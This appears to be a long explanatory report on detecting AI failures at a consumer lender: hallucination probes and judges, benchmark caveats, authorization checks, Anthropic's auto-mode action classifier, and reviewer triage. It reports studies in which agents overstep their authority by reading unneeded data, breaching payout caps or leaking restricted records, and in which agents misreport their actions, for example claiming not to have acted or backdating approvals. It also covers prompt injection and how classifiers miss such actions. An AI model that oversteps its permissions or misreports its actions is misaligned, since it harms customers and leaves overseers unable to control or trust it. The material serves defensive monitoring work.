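As a language model produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate whether the answer is wrong. To build one, engineers run the model on several thousand questions with known answers, record the activations at the last word of each response, and train the classifier to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to each answer.

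A variant that takes less compute trains a probe to predict semantic entropy, so no one has to label answers as right or wrong. The probe shares the method's weakness, because a self-consistent error has low entropy and the probe learns to score it as safe. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that the original 2024 work found these probes detected hallucinations about as well as sampling. A later comparison, described below, found a considerable gap between the two.

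Probes do better than semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, but they lose accuracy when the topic changes. In the study by Tan and colleagues, probes trained and tested on the same question set averaged an AUROC of about 0.81 on those errors. Probes trained on school science questions and tested on trivia, or the reverse, averaged about 0.75. Both sets consist of short general-knowledge questions, so a probe trained on either could lose more accuracy when applied to loan conditions.

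The lender rents its assistant's model from a supplier and normally can't read the activations, but it could feed the assistant's answers into an openly available model and probe that model instead. Tan and colleagues tested this on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, again on self-consistent errors. A probe on the Qwen model itself had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.813 for a probe on a different 3-billion-parameter model and 0.874 for one on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The outside model may help because models tend to make different mistakes. Among the questions on which one Qwen model repeated an error, the large Llama repeated the same error on only 9.6%. That advantage would disappear if both models worked from the same truncated document.

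### How the detectors compare in recent tests

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared several detectors on the same models. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta:

| | TriviaQA (general trivia) | BioASQ (biomedical) | MedicalQA (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained to predict entropy | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
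| A second type of probe | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Share of answers that were right | 64% | 48% | 22% |

Semantic entropy clearly performs best on trivia, but on medical questions it does no better than the probability the model assigned to its own wording, which takes no extra computation to record. Semantic entropy's score falls similarly with another small model, Qwen3 4B, from 0.84 on trivia to 0.65 on medical questions. Researchers have used TriviaQA heavily, and a buyer who sees only a TriviaQA score should expect a lower score on specialist text.

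AUROC also makes detectors look more useful than they are, because it averages over all possible thresholds and the lender must choose one. It can be converted into recall and a false positive rate by assuming that the scores of sound and faulty answers follow bell curves of equal width:

| AUROC | Recall when the detector flags 2% of sound answers | Sound answers flagged to reach 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
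| 0.69 | 9% | 56% |
| 0.79 | 18% | 38% |
| 0.88 | 35% | 21% |
| 0.98 | 80% | 2% |

The lender's detector would need an AUROC of about 0.98 to have 80% recall at a 2% false positive rate. None of the sampling methods or probes comes close to that on the question sets above. An entailment check has the advantage of comparing answers with the source text, but its recall and false positive rate still have to be measured on the lender's own answers.

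That measurement requires perhaps 200 faulty answers and 1,000 sound ones, labelled by people, to estimate recall to within about 6 percentage points and the false positive rate to within about 1. If the faulty answers came from the detector's own past flags, its recall would appear to be 100%. Complaints and the audit sample are better sources but supply few cases. Engineers can add more by altering sound answers, such as by changing a deadline or deleting a condition, though these planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

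Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four hallucination detectors on two small models compressed to run on a phone or laptop, using 200 TriviaQA questions per model. The detectors' ranking nearly reversed from one model to the other. On one model, counting the words shared between sampled answers scored 0.84 and semantic entropy scored 0.69. On the other, the word count scored 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.89. Mittal and Mittal conclude that published rankings don't carry over to small compressed models.

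The study has too little data to support that conclusion. By its grading, the two models answered only 12 and 5 questions correctly, so the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 6% here and 64% in the comparison above. Compression seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference, and a fault in the prompts or the automatic grading seems a more likely cause.

Mittal and Mittal did find such a fault in a second test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a standard automatic grader marked about 60% of the answers as right, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. Measured against those labels, all four detectors scored close to chance. The study also cites earlier work on benchmarks whose inputs contain the correct answer, which makes a crude text comparison look like an excellent detector. Before relying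 on any automatic labels, the lender should have people check one or two hundred of them.

### Language models as judges

A *judge* is a second language model that is given the question, the passages and the answer, and is asked to decide whether the passages support the answer. It can handle support spread over several passages, or a condition that the answer leaves out, better than a small entailment model. The instructions should require the judge to quote the supporting passage for every claim. An exact text search can then confirm that each quotation appears in the passages, which catches some of the judge's own hallucinations.

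Models used as judges still make many errors. Dussert had four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, answer yes-or-no checklists about 49 labelled cases. The models agreed with the labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Changing the order of the questions moved agreement by up to 25 percentage points. The cases concerned legal compliance rather than hallucination, and large models would probably do better, but the order effect is easy to test on any judge.

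Shared errors are most likely when the lender uses the same model for both the assistant and the judge. If the model has learned from its training data that late fees are usually $35, it may write that figure and later accept it. A judge from another developer reduces this risk. Dussert cites research in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge, at about a seventh of the cost. Dussert also proposes sending a case to a person when the judges disagree. But agreement between judges is weak evidence if they all received the same incomplete passages.

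Judges can also prefer fluent or familiar text. One study Dussert reviews, of 2,245 job profiles, found that models favoured applications written by a model of their own family regardless of quality, with a measured bias of 67% to 82%. Other studies found preferences for longer answers and particular styles. An engineer at the lender can test for this by rewriting 100 faulty answers in polished prose and 100 sound ones in clumsy prose, without changing any facts. A reliable judge should give the rewritten answers the same verdicts as the originals.

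An update to the judge can look like a change in the assistant, because a judge with a higher false positive rate flags more answers even if the assistant is no worse. The lender should store the judge's version with every verdict and run the old and new versions on the same answers for a few days before switching. Reviewers then need to read only the answers on which the two versions disagree to see which version is right more often.

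Because of their cost, judges work best as a second stage. Say the entailment check flags its usual 2,390 answers, and a judge keeps 90% of the real faults and dismisses 80% of the false alarms:

| | Entailment check alone | Followed by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 400 | 360 |
| Sound answers flagged | 1,990 | 398 |
| Precision | 17% | 47% |
| Recall | 80% | 72% |

People would have to read 758 answers a day instead of 2,390, but 40 more faults would go undetected. The lender should audit a sample of what the judge dismisses, because the judge will probably be wrong most often on the polished, plausible errors that customers also believe.

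### What published hallucination rates measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 models, a range that many articles repeat and credit to the report. The rates come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the company Artificial Analysis, and are not the share of answers that are false.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how the benchmark works. A model receives 6,000 hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without documents or search tools. Its instructions are to answer only if confident. Another language model grades the answers, and the hallucination rate is

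$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{unanswered}}$$

Correct answers don't appear in the formula, so the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. A model can have a much higher rate than another and still make fewer errors, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate |
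|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Model B | 20 | 24 | 56 | 30% |

The same conversion works for real results. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly.

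Later accounts have repeated the 22% to 94% range without its definition. Stanford HAI's own web summary, *Responsible AI* (2026), puts the range under a heading about knowledge and belief, directly before results from a separate benchmark, KaBLE. KaBLE tests whether models can handle a user's false beliefs, and GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones stated in the first person. The United Nations University (UNU) then presented the range as a KaBLE result. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) quotes the range without its definition and treats GPT-4o's fall in accuracy as evidence that hallucination rates are unstable.

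The figures are also out of date. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so the new rates aren't directly comparable with the old ones. A model can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer, so the model with the lowest rate isn't necessarily the most knowledgeable. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

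The lender's assistant works from documents, so rates for summarizing are closer to its task. The Stanford HAI report also includes a leaderboard by the company Vectara, on which the 15 best models added unsupported information to between 1.8% and 5.4% of their summaries of news articles. A detection model produces these rates, so its mistakes affect them. If it wrongly flagged 2% of sound summaries, even a model that never hallucinated would show a hallucination rate of 2%.

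The lender has to get the rate for its own customers and documents from its reviewers and the audit sample, because none of these benchmarks can provide it.

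## Detecting agent actions outside policy

An agent can answer a customer's question correctly and still break policy, for instance by reading someone else's records to find the answer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a risk of authorization, not capability. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer its limits from context. Task completion rates won't reveal the problem, so a detector has to compare each action with what the agent was allowed to do.

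### What makes a call unauthorized

Five things can put a tool call outside policy:

| What is wrong | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
| The tool | The agent uses the credit-limit tool, which no rule lets it use |
| The arguments | It refunds $300 with a tool that it may use only up to $100 |
| The data | It reads the account of a customer's husband to answer her question |
| The destination | It emails a correct statement to an address that isn't on file |
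| The consent | A customer asks what closing her card would cost, and the agent closes it |

Software can usually catch the first four by comparing the call with a list or an account record. Consent is harder to check because the same call can be right for one customer and wrong for another. If the customer had written "please close my card", the agent should have closed it. The detector therefore needs her message as well as the call, and has to judge whether the message authorizes the call's effect.

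Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be too eager to help, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow instructions planted in text it reads (*prompt injection*), or pursue a goal of its own. Blocking the action prevents the harm in all four cases, so a check doesn't need to identify the reason first.

### A short policy and three requests

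A simplified policy for the lender's agent could look like this:

1. The agent may refund fees up to $100 each, and up to $200 per customer in any 30 days.
2. It pays refunds only into the bank account on file for that customer (the payee account).
3. It may change the payee account only after a member of staff has approved that change.
4. It may read only the records of the customer who made the request.
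5. The system blocks any call that no rule allows.

Every call gets one of three answers: allow, ask or deny. "Ask" holds the call until a person decides. *Metis* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, uses the same three answers.

The first customer wants a $30 late fee back. The amount is within both limits and the money goes to the account on file, so the system allows the refund.

The second customer writes that she has changed banks and wants her refunds sent to a new account. Under Rule 3, the decision becomes "ask". The message could be from a thief, so a member of staff phones her on the number already on file and then approves the change. The approval should name the customer and the new account number, and it should expire within the hour. If it read only "payee change approved", the agent could use it for a different account.

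The third customer receives three refunds of $80 in one week, each in a separate conversation.

| Refund | Checked alone | Total in 30 days | Checked against the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $80 | Allow | $80 | Allow |
| Wednesday, $80 | Allow | $160 | Allow |
| Friday, $80 | Allow | $240 | Block |

The total has to come from the payment system, because the agent may have no record of Monday's conversation. The payment system also has to check the total and add the new refund in one step. Otherwise, if two more $80 refunds arrive together after Monday's, the system could check each against a total of $80, and both would pass.

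Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company with five customer service agents. Each agent had its own approval limit, and all five shared a cap on the total paid to any one customer. Although the agents could look up earlier payments, their combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and each of the ten models tested breached it at least once. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

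After a repair to the workflow's controls, the cap held in all 20 new runs. But those runs used a single model setup, while the 60 original runs covered ten models with breach rates from 33% to 100%. Zero breaches in 20 runs is also compatible with a true breach rate of up to 17%. The experiment is good evidence that agents don't reliably keep a shared total themselves, but weaker evidence of how much the repair helped.

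### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 648 simulated tasks in seven fields, including finance and IT. They use *authorization drift* to mean an agent exceeding its authority during a single task, without an attacker. The term doesn't refer to departure from a baseline or change from month to month.

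Each task has a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no authority to take. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email can use the contact record it received, or it can also search a manager's mailbox for background. A fixed rule compares the agent's calls with a list of violations, and a language model judges whether the agent completed the task. These are four of the models:

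| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority | Completed the task within its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81% | 25% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The most capable models exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick rarely did so, but it also rarely completed its tasks. A buyer who looked only at task completion would choose Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen over Mistral, even though Mistral did better in the last column.

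For nearly every model, the most common violation was fetching data that the task didn't need. This usually happened early in the run, while agents tended to widen the task itself later. The pattern is consistent with agents trying too hard to help, although the study can't establish the cause. In the three models with the highest rates, tasks that led to at least one violation did so in about 85% of their runs. An engineer at the lender who finds such a task can therefore replay it to test a fix.

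On 86% of the tasks, at least one run completed the task without a violation. But a person who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 14, so some violations may have been hard to avoid.

The study is a stress test, so it doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The automatic filter accepted a task only if two trial models exceeded their authority in at least two of eight runs. One of those trial models, Qwen3.6 35B, had the highest violation rate in the study, and selecting tasks this way would tend to produce that result.

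Results from more ordinary work are milder. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three recent models continue 100 real coding sessions in each of three scenarios. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how far a model went beyond the user's request, the averages were between 1.4 and 1.5, and about 70% of runs scored 1. However, the behaviour each scenario tested for appeared in between 1% and 94% of runs, depending more on the scenario than on the model. The lender would therefore learn little from a single overall rate and needs tests built from its own customers' requests.

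*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another benchmark, which tests whether agents stop when they should. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. In one task where the agent should not act, it has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 document, but the official registry gives the approved version as 2025. The agent passes a pair only if it acts when it should and refuses or asks when it should not, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

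The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks that called for action, but held back in only 59% of the others. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report.

In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only in a tool result. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that result and went ahead anyway. So the lender can't rely on the agent to heed a warning in the account record. Seven models also cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. To prevent a similar error in a payee change, software should block removal of the old account until the bank has confirmed the new one.

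Language models wrote these tasks, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also judged the answers. Each model attempted each task only once. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed, which makes the benchmark fairly credible. Newer models may do better on it.

### Five layers of checking

Since the agent's own restraint is unreliable, the lender needs checks that work without it. No single check covers all five kinds of violation.

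| Layer | What it does at the lender | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Least permissions | The agent's login doesn't open the credit-limit tool or other customers' records | Misuse of a permission the agent needs |
| Fixed rules outside the model | Software compares each call with the policy and the payment records | Anything that depends on meaning, such as consent |
| Classifier | A second model judges whether the customer asked for this effect | Consent it misreads, and effects that the text of the call doesn't show |
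| Review of whole sequences | Software and reviewers examine many calls together | Patterns nobody thought of, and harm that precedes the last step |
| Network and system logs | Payment, database and network records show what took place | Whether anyone consented, and often the chance to prevent the harm |

The simplest safeguard is to limit the agent's permissions. For each request, the lender can issue the agent a temporary login that opens only that customer's records. If the agent hands the work to another agent, it has to pass on the same limits. Ma and colleagues tested such a handoff to a specialist agent that had wider access than the person making the request. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have checked what the requester was allowed to see, but it did not do so in any of the 90 runs. After a fix that passed on the requester's permissions,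 no restricted information leaked in 20 runs, and all 20 requests still got a response.

MI9 (Wang et al.) also recommends that the system review permissions whenever an agent's goal changes. An agent that has finished an address change no longer needs access to the address tool, even if the conversation continues.

Many organizations seem to skip this layer. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers covered in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor, and the only expert it quotes works for a security vendor, so the exact figures should be read with some caution.

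Fixed rules belong outside the model because the model can fail to follow an instruction in a prompt. Software that checks the amount against $100 gives the same answer every time. But such rules can express only part of a policy. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which compares written security instructions for coding agents with built-in permission controls, gives the example "never commit secrets" (never store passwords in the shared code). A permission rule can match a command, a file path or a web domain, but it doesn't inspect the content. The lender has the same difficulty with "never tell a customer anything about another customer".

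The order of the rules also matters. Metis checks for planning mode, in which the agent may only prepare changes, before it applies the ordinary rules, so an old permission can't let a change through. When a rule conflicts with a model's assessment, the rule should take precedence. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), explicit rules override the model's score, and a weak "allow" from the model becomes "ask".

Stricter guardrail settings can block lawful requests. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) proposes accepting a change to a guardrail only if the guardrail blocks the forbidden effects, returns usable decisions, and still allows a list of lawful requests fixed beforehand, such as routine refunds. In its experiments, one reviewing model blocked every forbidden effect but also turned down lawful requests in every repetition. The lender could keep 200 ordinary requests and rerun them after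 each policy change to check that they are still allowed.

### The classifier in Claude Code

The fullest public account of an action classifier concerns Anthropic's Claude Code. In its original manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, software makes the decision instead. It sorts calls into three tiers:

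1. Tools that only read, such as file search, run without a check, as do specific commands that the user has chosen to allow always. Auto mode suspends permissions so broad that they would let almost any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

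At the lender, looking up the fee schedule might belong in the first tier, adding a note to an account in the second, and issuing a refund in the third.

The classifier is a language model with more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or sending internal data outside. It works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags a call, the second reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

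Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations because the agent might use them to argue that the user had already agreed. It also removes tool results, such as web pages and file contents, because they could contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. Without tool results, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

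Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the explanations and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

| | Sound calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Simulated data theft missed (1,000 cases) |
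|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 calls are overeager. The first stage alone would catch 93 of them and block about 8,500 sound calls. Both stages together would catch 83 and block about 400 sound calls. Adding the second stage would therefore miss 10 more overeager calls but avoid roughly 8,100 wrongful blocks, raising precision from 1% to 17%. That is a sensible trade for a programmer's assistant. For payee changes, which are rare and costly to get wrong, the lender might do better to use only the strict first stage and send everything it flags to staff.

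These are Anthropic's own figures, and the most important one, the 17% miss rate, is based on only 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include reads and edits from the first two tiers. If they do, the false positive rate among the calls that reach the classifier is higher than 0.4%.

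In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it accepted "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. The lender can avoid part of the problem by having the agent ask a precise question before any irreversible step, such as "Do you want me to close card 4417 today?", and having the software proceed only if the user answers "yes".

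When auto mode blocks a call, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode hands the session to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this to every plan. Anthropic had meanwhile added rules for actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, and a check on whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. The safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with simulated attacks before and after the improvements, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns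 against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were deliberately malicious. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Unlike the agent's explanations, these facts come from a source that the agent's arguments can't influence. The lender's systems could likewise send the customer's refund total and the date of her last payee change directly to the lender's classifier.

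### Reviewing whole sequences

Some rules concern the order of events, and the conformance engine in MI9 tracks these step by step. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent's call to the bank transfer tool puts the rule into a "pending approval" state. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the rule is satisfied. Otherwise, the engine reports a violation.

This design detects an unapproved transfer but may not prevent it, because the money could leave during those 60 seconds. The lender should hold the payment until the approval arrives. Delayed records are another weakness. Wang and colleagues maintain that events arriving too late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. That seems wrong for this rule, since an approval that reaches the engine after 70 seconds would make a properly approved transfer look unapproved.

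Rules like these find only the patterns that someone has described. A language model can look for others by reading the complete record of a task. Ma and colleagues gave such a model 100 records, 44 of which contained a known failure, and it found all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Some of those were probably real, but a reviewer has to spend time checking each one.

The format of the auditor's report greatly affected how easily a reviewer could check its findings. When the auditor had to cite specific steps for each finding, 80 of its 81 findings cited real entries in the record. When the same model wrote free text, only 42 of 87 did. A real entry can still fail to prove the claim, but a reviewer can check it in a minute. Results also depend heavily on the model. Another model given the same instructions found only 18 of the 44 failures.

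### Records the agent doesn't write

An agent's own report is poor evidence of what it did. Liu and colleagues found that in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, the agent took the action and then claimed it hadn't. *The Agent Knew* (2026) includes a case where an agent received approval after it had acted but reported the approval as if it had come first. Only timestamps from another system can correct such a report.

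Even an accurate list of calls may not show what they did. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command starts a destructive program, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same wording. With the five approval systems that judged only text, harm occurred in 63% to 94% of the dangerous tasks.

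The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records the requests the program makes to the operating system. A language model then compares the observed effects with the user's request and keeps or undoes them. Caper failed to prevent harm in 8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1% of their harmless counterparts. Summarizing the record made this practical. In a second set of tests, the median size was 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record and 0.9 kilobytes for the summary.

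Claude Code's auto mode was one of the five systems, and 63% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with it. Wu and colleagues replaced both the agent and the classifier with models from other developers, so this figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. They also designed the tasks around the weakness that their own system addresses, and ran each task only once. But regardless of the percentages, no classifier can judge an effect that is absent from its input.

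Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, and a refund leaves the lender at once. The closest the lender can come is to compare its own systems' records every night. Each refund in the payment system should match an allowed call in the policy log, with the same customer, amount and destination account. A refund with no matching call means something paid out money without passing the policy check. Database logs can show reads that don't appear in the payment records, and network logs can show connections to addresses that aren't on the approved list. The agent must not be able to edit any of these logs.

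Such a comparison wouldn't reveal a refund that followed every rule but that the customer never requested. Its results can also arrive up to a day late, and many organizations don't have the records it requires. In the survey that Help Net Security reported, 84% of respondents claimed to know how their AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

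## Deciding which events go to a person and how fast

Once a detector raises an event, the triage analyst has to decide who should review it, by when, and what happens if that person doesn't respond. At the lender, these decisions depend on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects and how far the analyst can trust the detector.

| Event | Severity | Can the lender undo it? | People affected | Detector confidence | Recipient | Deadline | If nobody answers |
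|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to change a payee account without approval | High | No, once money has left | 1 | High (fixed rule) | Security | 15 minutes | The call stays blocked and the agent loses the tool |
| The assistant gives one customer an unsupported sum or deadline | Medium | Yes, if she hasn't acted on it | 1 | Medium | Expert on loan terms | 4 working hours | She gets a message that the answer is unconfirmed |
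| The same false answer has reached many customers | High | Mostly, at a cost | 340 | High (a person confirmed it) | Assistant's owner, with compliance | 1 hour | The topic switches off |
| May's approval ratio is 0.75 | High | Partly | About 600 | High (4,000 applicants) | Compliance | 2 working days | The head of lending takes over; refusals just below the cut-off, in every group, wait for staff |
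| A ratio of 0.78 rests on 30 applicants | Unknown | Partly | Perhaps 4 | Low | Compliance | Next monthly review | The event stays open until next month's figures arrive |
| 35% of applicants come from a new website | Medium | No, for loans already made | 7,000 a month | High for the change, low for any harm | Scoring model's owner | 5 working days | Staff decide that website's borderline applications |

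The lender set the deadlines itself, based mainly on how fast the harm grows. The false answer about postponed payments reached 340 customers between Friday and Tuesday, so each hour of delay adds three or four more. The approval gap adds about 20 refusals a day, or about 40 over two days. The lender can reconsider those refusals, and compliance needs the two days to compare applicants with similar debts.

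### Who should receive which event

Drift goes to the scoring model's owner because she knows what changed in March and can recalibrate the model or restrict its use. She shouldn't judge the bias event, since she would be assessing her own model and can't see which groups the applicants belong to. Compliance can see this and decide whether a factor such as debt legitimately explains part of the gap.

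A false answer needs a reviewer who knows the loan terms, because a wrong fee in a well-written sentence looks right to anyone else. A forbidden tool call goes to security staff because it may result from an attack, such as an instruction planted in an account note. They can revoke the agent's login and search other agents' logs for the same instruction.

Some events could belong to either of two departments. Rao and colleagues record that a participant in the NIST workshops asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security vulnerability, and that the answer was still unclear. The lender avoids this problem by sending everything to one triage desk, which assigns each event a single owner. If security finds that a colleague's careless note caused the agent's attempt to raise a credit limit, it passes the event to the head of customer service, but security remains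 responsible until she accepts it.

### When an action has to wait

An action should wait for a reviewer's decision if a mistake would be hard to undo and a delay would do little harm. A change of payee account meets both conditions, because a thief could collect the money within minutes, while a review would delay a genuine customer by an hour. A $30 refund can go out at once and be reviewed later, since the lender can charge the fee again. A refusal letter can wait a few days because US law allows 30 days. An answer from the assistant can't wait for hours, so the practical alternative is to replace a doubtful answer with a referral to staff.

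Narayanan and Nagaraj sort an agent's tools into four classes: reading internal data, reading outside data, making reversible changes and making irreversible ones. They put drafts in the third class, and credit decisions and wire transfers in the fourth, which has ten times the weight of the first. They use the weights to score an agent's overall risk, but the classes would also serve as a first list of which tool calls must wait for human review. That list needs checking against real effects, because a change of address, for example, is reversible only until the lender posts a new card there.

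Review can achieve little after an irreversible step, as instant payments show. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, settles transfers in seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims in 2025, mostly because too little was left in the receiving accounts. Brazilian banks may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day and 60 at night. In the paper's simulation, the payment goes through if no analyst decides in time. With one staff rota, 52% of alerts expired this way.

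The default action when nobody answers therefore deserves as much thought as the deadline. Marín and Chaudhary propose that automatic controls may tighten an agent's limits but never relax them, and the lender's table follows this principle. Without an answer, the system never releases a held payment or switches a topic back on. The principle is untested, and every false alarm that nobody resolves leaves another restriction in place, so each automatic restriction needs an owner and a review date.

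### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

$$p \times H \times c > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a fault, $H$ the harm if nobody corrects it, $c$ the chance that the reviewer corrects it in time, and $C$ the cost of the review. With $400 of harm, a 60% chance of correction and a $5 review, the threshold is

$$p > \frac{5}{400 \times 0.6} \approx 2.1\%$$

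About 17% of the assistant's flagged answers are faulty, so reviewing one prevents $40 of harm on average. Only about 0.1% of the unflagged answers are faulty, so reviewing one prevents an average of 25 cents of harm. The lender still audits a sample of unflagged answers to measure recall, the share of all faulty answers that get flagged.

The threshold falls as the harm rises. It is 56% for a wrong card fee that would cost the customer $15, and 0.17% for a wrong answer about mortgage repayment that would cost her $5,000. Reviewers should therefore start with the flags that have the highest $p \times H$, not those with the highest detector confidence.

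If the reviewer reaches the case three days late and the chance of correction has dropped to 20%, the threshold rises to 6.25%. The rule suits only harms that can be priced, so the lender shouldn't use it to decide whether to investigate possible discrimination.

### How many reviewers the lender needs

A reviewer can handle about 70 flagged answers a day, or one every seven minutes. (An audit check takes only two minutes because the auditor doesn't have to judge the harm or look for similar cases.) Reviewing all 2,390 of the assistant's daily flags would take 35 people.

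A second filter reduces this sharply. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real faults and 10% of the false alarms, which makes it stricter than the judge described earlier:

| | Detector alone | With second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults flagged | 400 | 360 |
| Sound answers flagged | 1,990 | 199 |
| Total to review | 2,390 | 559 |
| Overall recall | 80% | 72% |
| People needed | 35 | 8 |

The filter dismisses 1,831 flags a day, of which 40 are real faults, and that 2.2% is almost exactly the break-even rate. Reviewing all the dismissed flags would prevent $9,600 of harm a day and cost $9,155, but the lender would have to hire 27 more people to gain the $445 difference.

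Eight people can review 560 flags a day, so they can only just clear 559. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that flags arrive at random during an eight-hour day and that reviews vary in length, gives these long-run averages:

| Reviewers | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.8% | About 8 working hours |
| 9 | 89% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 80% | Under 2 minutes |

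The wait climbs so steeply because a team can't save idle time from a quiet hour to handle the extra flags from a busy one. Those flags stay in the queue, and a team with little spare capacity takes a very long time to clear them. If flags rise by 10%, eight people fall behind by another 55 flags every day, while ten people still have a load of only 88%.

Specialists who work alone are affected most. For one person with an average review time $s$ and a load $\rho$, the average wait is

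$$s \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

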